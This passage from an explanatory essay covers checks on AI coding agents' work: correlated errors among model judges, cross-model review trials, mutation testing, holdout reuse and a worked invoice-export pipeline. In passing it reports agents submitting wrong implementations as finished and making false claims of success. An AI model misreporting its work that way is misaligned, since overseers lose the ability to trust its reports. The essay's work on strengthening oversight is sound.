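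StrongDM's published results are mostly products and demonstrations. By October 2025 the three-person team had working demos of its coding agent, the copied services and a crowd of simulated users. It later released CXDB, a system of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversations, and Attractor, a coding agent published as three specification files with no code. McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, defect rates or comparison with a conventional team, so it shows that a small team can work this way but not how reliable the software is.

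McCarthy also writes that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room to improve. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

### Whether a different model is an independent checker

The obvious answer to Stanford's objection is to have a different company's model judge the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much models from different companies differ, using their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

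| Collection of answers | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

A checker that solves the problem itself and approves any matching answer will miss errors it shares with the worker. When two HELM models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but models from different developers can also share errors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

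More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across developers. Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, marking another model's answer right when it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. In parallel work, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

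The 60% figure may not apply to code, because a program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Three trials from 2026 tested actual reviews.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 draft solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft and submitted a final program without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

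| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised Codex's results by 18.1 points, but Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so much of the benefit may come from having any review at all. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 failing ones and broke 13 working ones, and no pairing beat Claude alone. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the writer.

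These reviewers had to submit a program every time instead of simply approving or rejecting the draft, which probably encouraged needless rewriting. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed stray formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the answer. Reviewing Codex's drafts added $0.12 to $0.25 per problem, but a change to a real project would cost more to review.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

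Even the two models in the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors alone and GPT-5.4 found 64, but together they found fewer than the 96 or so expected if they had found errors independently. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some errors are hard for everyone to find. The mixed pair also did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether the gain came from mixing models or from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did worse on its own than Claude did in a fresh session.

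Song acknowledges weaknesses in the data. A program compared words and line numbers to determine which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the results. The descriptions of the errors were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The figure of 85 also came from one of the better pairings of runs.

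Cuadron and Gupta's trial is closest to a promotion gate. Each of ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations, which the same ten models had written, and could run tests before deciding. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

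The best reviewer's acceptance rate for correct work was only 15 percentage points higher than its rate for wrong work, which limits how much an approval can show. If 60% of the work is correct before review, at most about 64% of the work approved by one of the lenient models would be correct. For a strict reviewer, the figure could reach about 70% at best, but it would also reject a large share of the correct work. The sample was hard because the authoring agents had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, but a reviewer at a promotion gate sees the same kind of work.

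Using a different model as the reviewer is thus a modest improvement on using a second copy of the same one. The evidence available to the reviewer may matter more. A fresh judge recognised most of the robot agents' false claims because the pictures showed the result, and FaithDetector did well because the session record contained the contradiction. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had a request and a program, but no record of the correct output.

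Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for unused evidence of the error. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those an agent had received the evidence but not acted on it. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading that evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failures, and that a task definition fixed at the start could have done so in 67%. A language model made these judgements from the records, and nobody reran the tasks with either safeguard in place.

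### Testing the tests

A team can also check the tests themselves, whoever wrote them. Cuadron and Gupta required every new test to fail on the code before the developers' change and pass on the code after it. Requiring the failure removes tests that accept anything, because they would pass on the old code too, and requiring the pass removes tests that reject correct work. Older tests also had to keep passing.

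Checking the second condition requires a correct program for comparison. These researchers had the developers' own version, but a team using an agent usually has only the agent's. As the SymPy bug showed, a lax or misaligned test can then meet both conditions even when the repair is wrong.

Mutation testing looks for easy tests. A tool makes many copies of the program and plants one small fault in each, such as replacing "before" with "on or before" or deleting a line. It then runs the tests on every copy. A test suite "kills" a faulty copy if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of copies killed:

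mutation score = copies killed / (copies made − copies whose behaviour did not change)

The second term in the denominator removes copies in which the edit makes no difference, since no test could detect them. Identifying these copies can take human effort, and running the whole suite on hundreds of copies takes computing time, but the surviving copies reveal particular gaps in the tests. For example, if a version of the export that drops the last invoice survives, the team knows which test to add.

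The method assumes that the original program is right, which can mislead. Suppose the tool changes UTC to Berlin time in one copy of the export. The agent's test uses an invoice dated one minute before the end of January in UTC, when it is already February in Berlin. The changed copy puts the invoice in February, so the test fails and the tool counts another fault detected, even though the changed copy is the correct program.

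### How held-out tests wear out

Even good held-out tests lose value with use. Suppose 100 hidden tests represent the work fairly, and an agent produces 20 versions that would each pass 80% of such tests in the long run. Some versions will do better than others on these 100 by chance, and if their results are independent, the best will pass about 87. A team that keeps that version and reports its score will overstate its quality by about 7 points, even though no agent saw the tests. On a new set of tests, that version would pass about 80%.

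A check becomes less reliable when each result shapes the next attempt. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in data analysis, where researchers fit a rule to one set of data and check it on another, the holdout. In one simulation, the labels were random, so no rule could predict them better than chance. Yet when an analyst repeatedly consulted the holdout while choosing which variables to use, the resulting rule seemed clearly better than chance on the holdout.

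The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. For every question, a program compares the answer from the first data set with the answer from the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst receives only the first answer and learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the holdout's answer with random noise added. Each such disclosure uses part of a fixed budget, and the holdout must be replaced when the budget runs out. With Thresholdout, the rule's apparent advantage disappeared in the simulation.

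For a coding agent, the visible tests serve as the first data set. A server could report only the visible score unless the hidden score was, say, 10 points lower. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the holdout is a random sample, so it doesn't cover a handful of tests chosen by an engineer. It is easier to apply the practical lessons, which are to limit the number of submissions, record them all and keep replacing the tests.

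This conflicts with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents repair more when they know which test failed. A team can get some of the benefit of both approaches by telling the agent which test failed, then treating that test as visible and adding a new hidden one. This takes a lot of work if people write every test by hand, but much less if ordinary business produces new cases, such as when an accountant closes a month in an invoicing system.

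### The invoice export under a separated process

The billing company could build its export again with these separations in place. The times and prices below are invented.

| Step | Who writes | What the agent sees | Who runs the check | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria | Accountant and engineer | All of it | Nobody yet | Accountant approves the wording | 2 hours each |
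| 2. Right answers | Accountant exports 12 closed months from her books | Two of the months | Nobody yet | Engineer chooses which months to hide | 1 hour |
| 3. Building | Agent writes the code and its own tests | Criteria and two months | Agent | Agent decides when to submit | $10 |
| 4. Extra tests | Another company's model, working from the criteria without the code | The tests, once written | Company's server, with planted faults | Engineer reviews the faults that survive | $10 and 1 hour |
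| 5. Hidden months | Nobody; the answers come from step 2 | Pass or fail, for up to three submissions | A separate platform team | A rule set in advance: every invoice in the right month | A few minutes |
| 6. Approval | Reviewer who does not report to the requester | Any comments | Reviewer compares the latest month with the books | Accountant accepts; reviewer merges | 1 hour each |

Suppose nobody thinks of time zones in step 1. The agent uses UTC again and its tests pass. The second model works from the same wording and may well use UTC too, in which case step 4 would reveal a missing test or two but not the main error. If the two visible months contain no invoice from just after midnight, the agent will see no sign of the error.

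The export fails at step 5 because it puts the invoice from 00:30 on 1 February in January, while the accountant's books put it in February, and the rule allows no exceptions. The agent learns only that the export failed. If the agent can't find the cause, the engineer can show it the February invoice, move that month to the visible set and hide the next month the accountant closes.

A small hidden set is likely to miss rare cases. If the firm issues invoices evenly around the clock, only about one in 720 falls in the first hour of a 30-day month, so a random sample of thirty invoices would include at least one of them about 4% of the time. Whole months from the books include every such invoice for those months, and a full year covers both winter and summer time.

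The process takes people a little over eight hours, for an export that an agent might write in twenty minutes. That is reasonable for software that determines a firm's accounts but excessive for changing the colour of a button. Most of the hours go into steps 1, 2 and 6, where someone who knows the business supplies or checks the answers. A team with less time could drop the second model first and keep the accountant's books.

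Some errors would still go undetected. After the repair, the criteria specify Berlin time, and all twelve months agree. The billing company then sells the export to a firm with a second office in Lisbon, which is an hour behind Berlin and keeps its own books. An invoice issued in Lisbon at 23:30 on 31 January appears in the February file. The agent's tests, the second model's tests and the hidden months all pass because their expected answers were all based on Berlin time.
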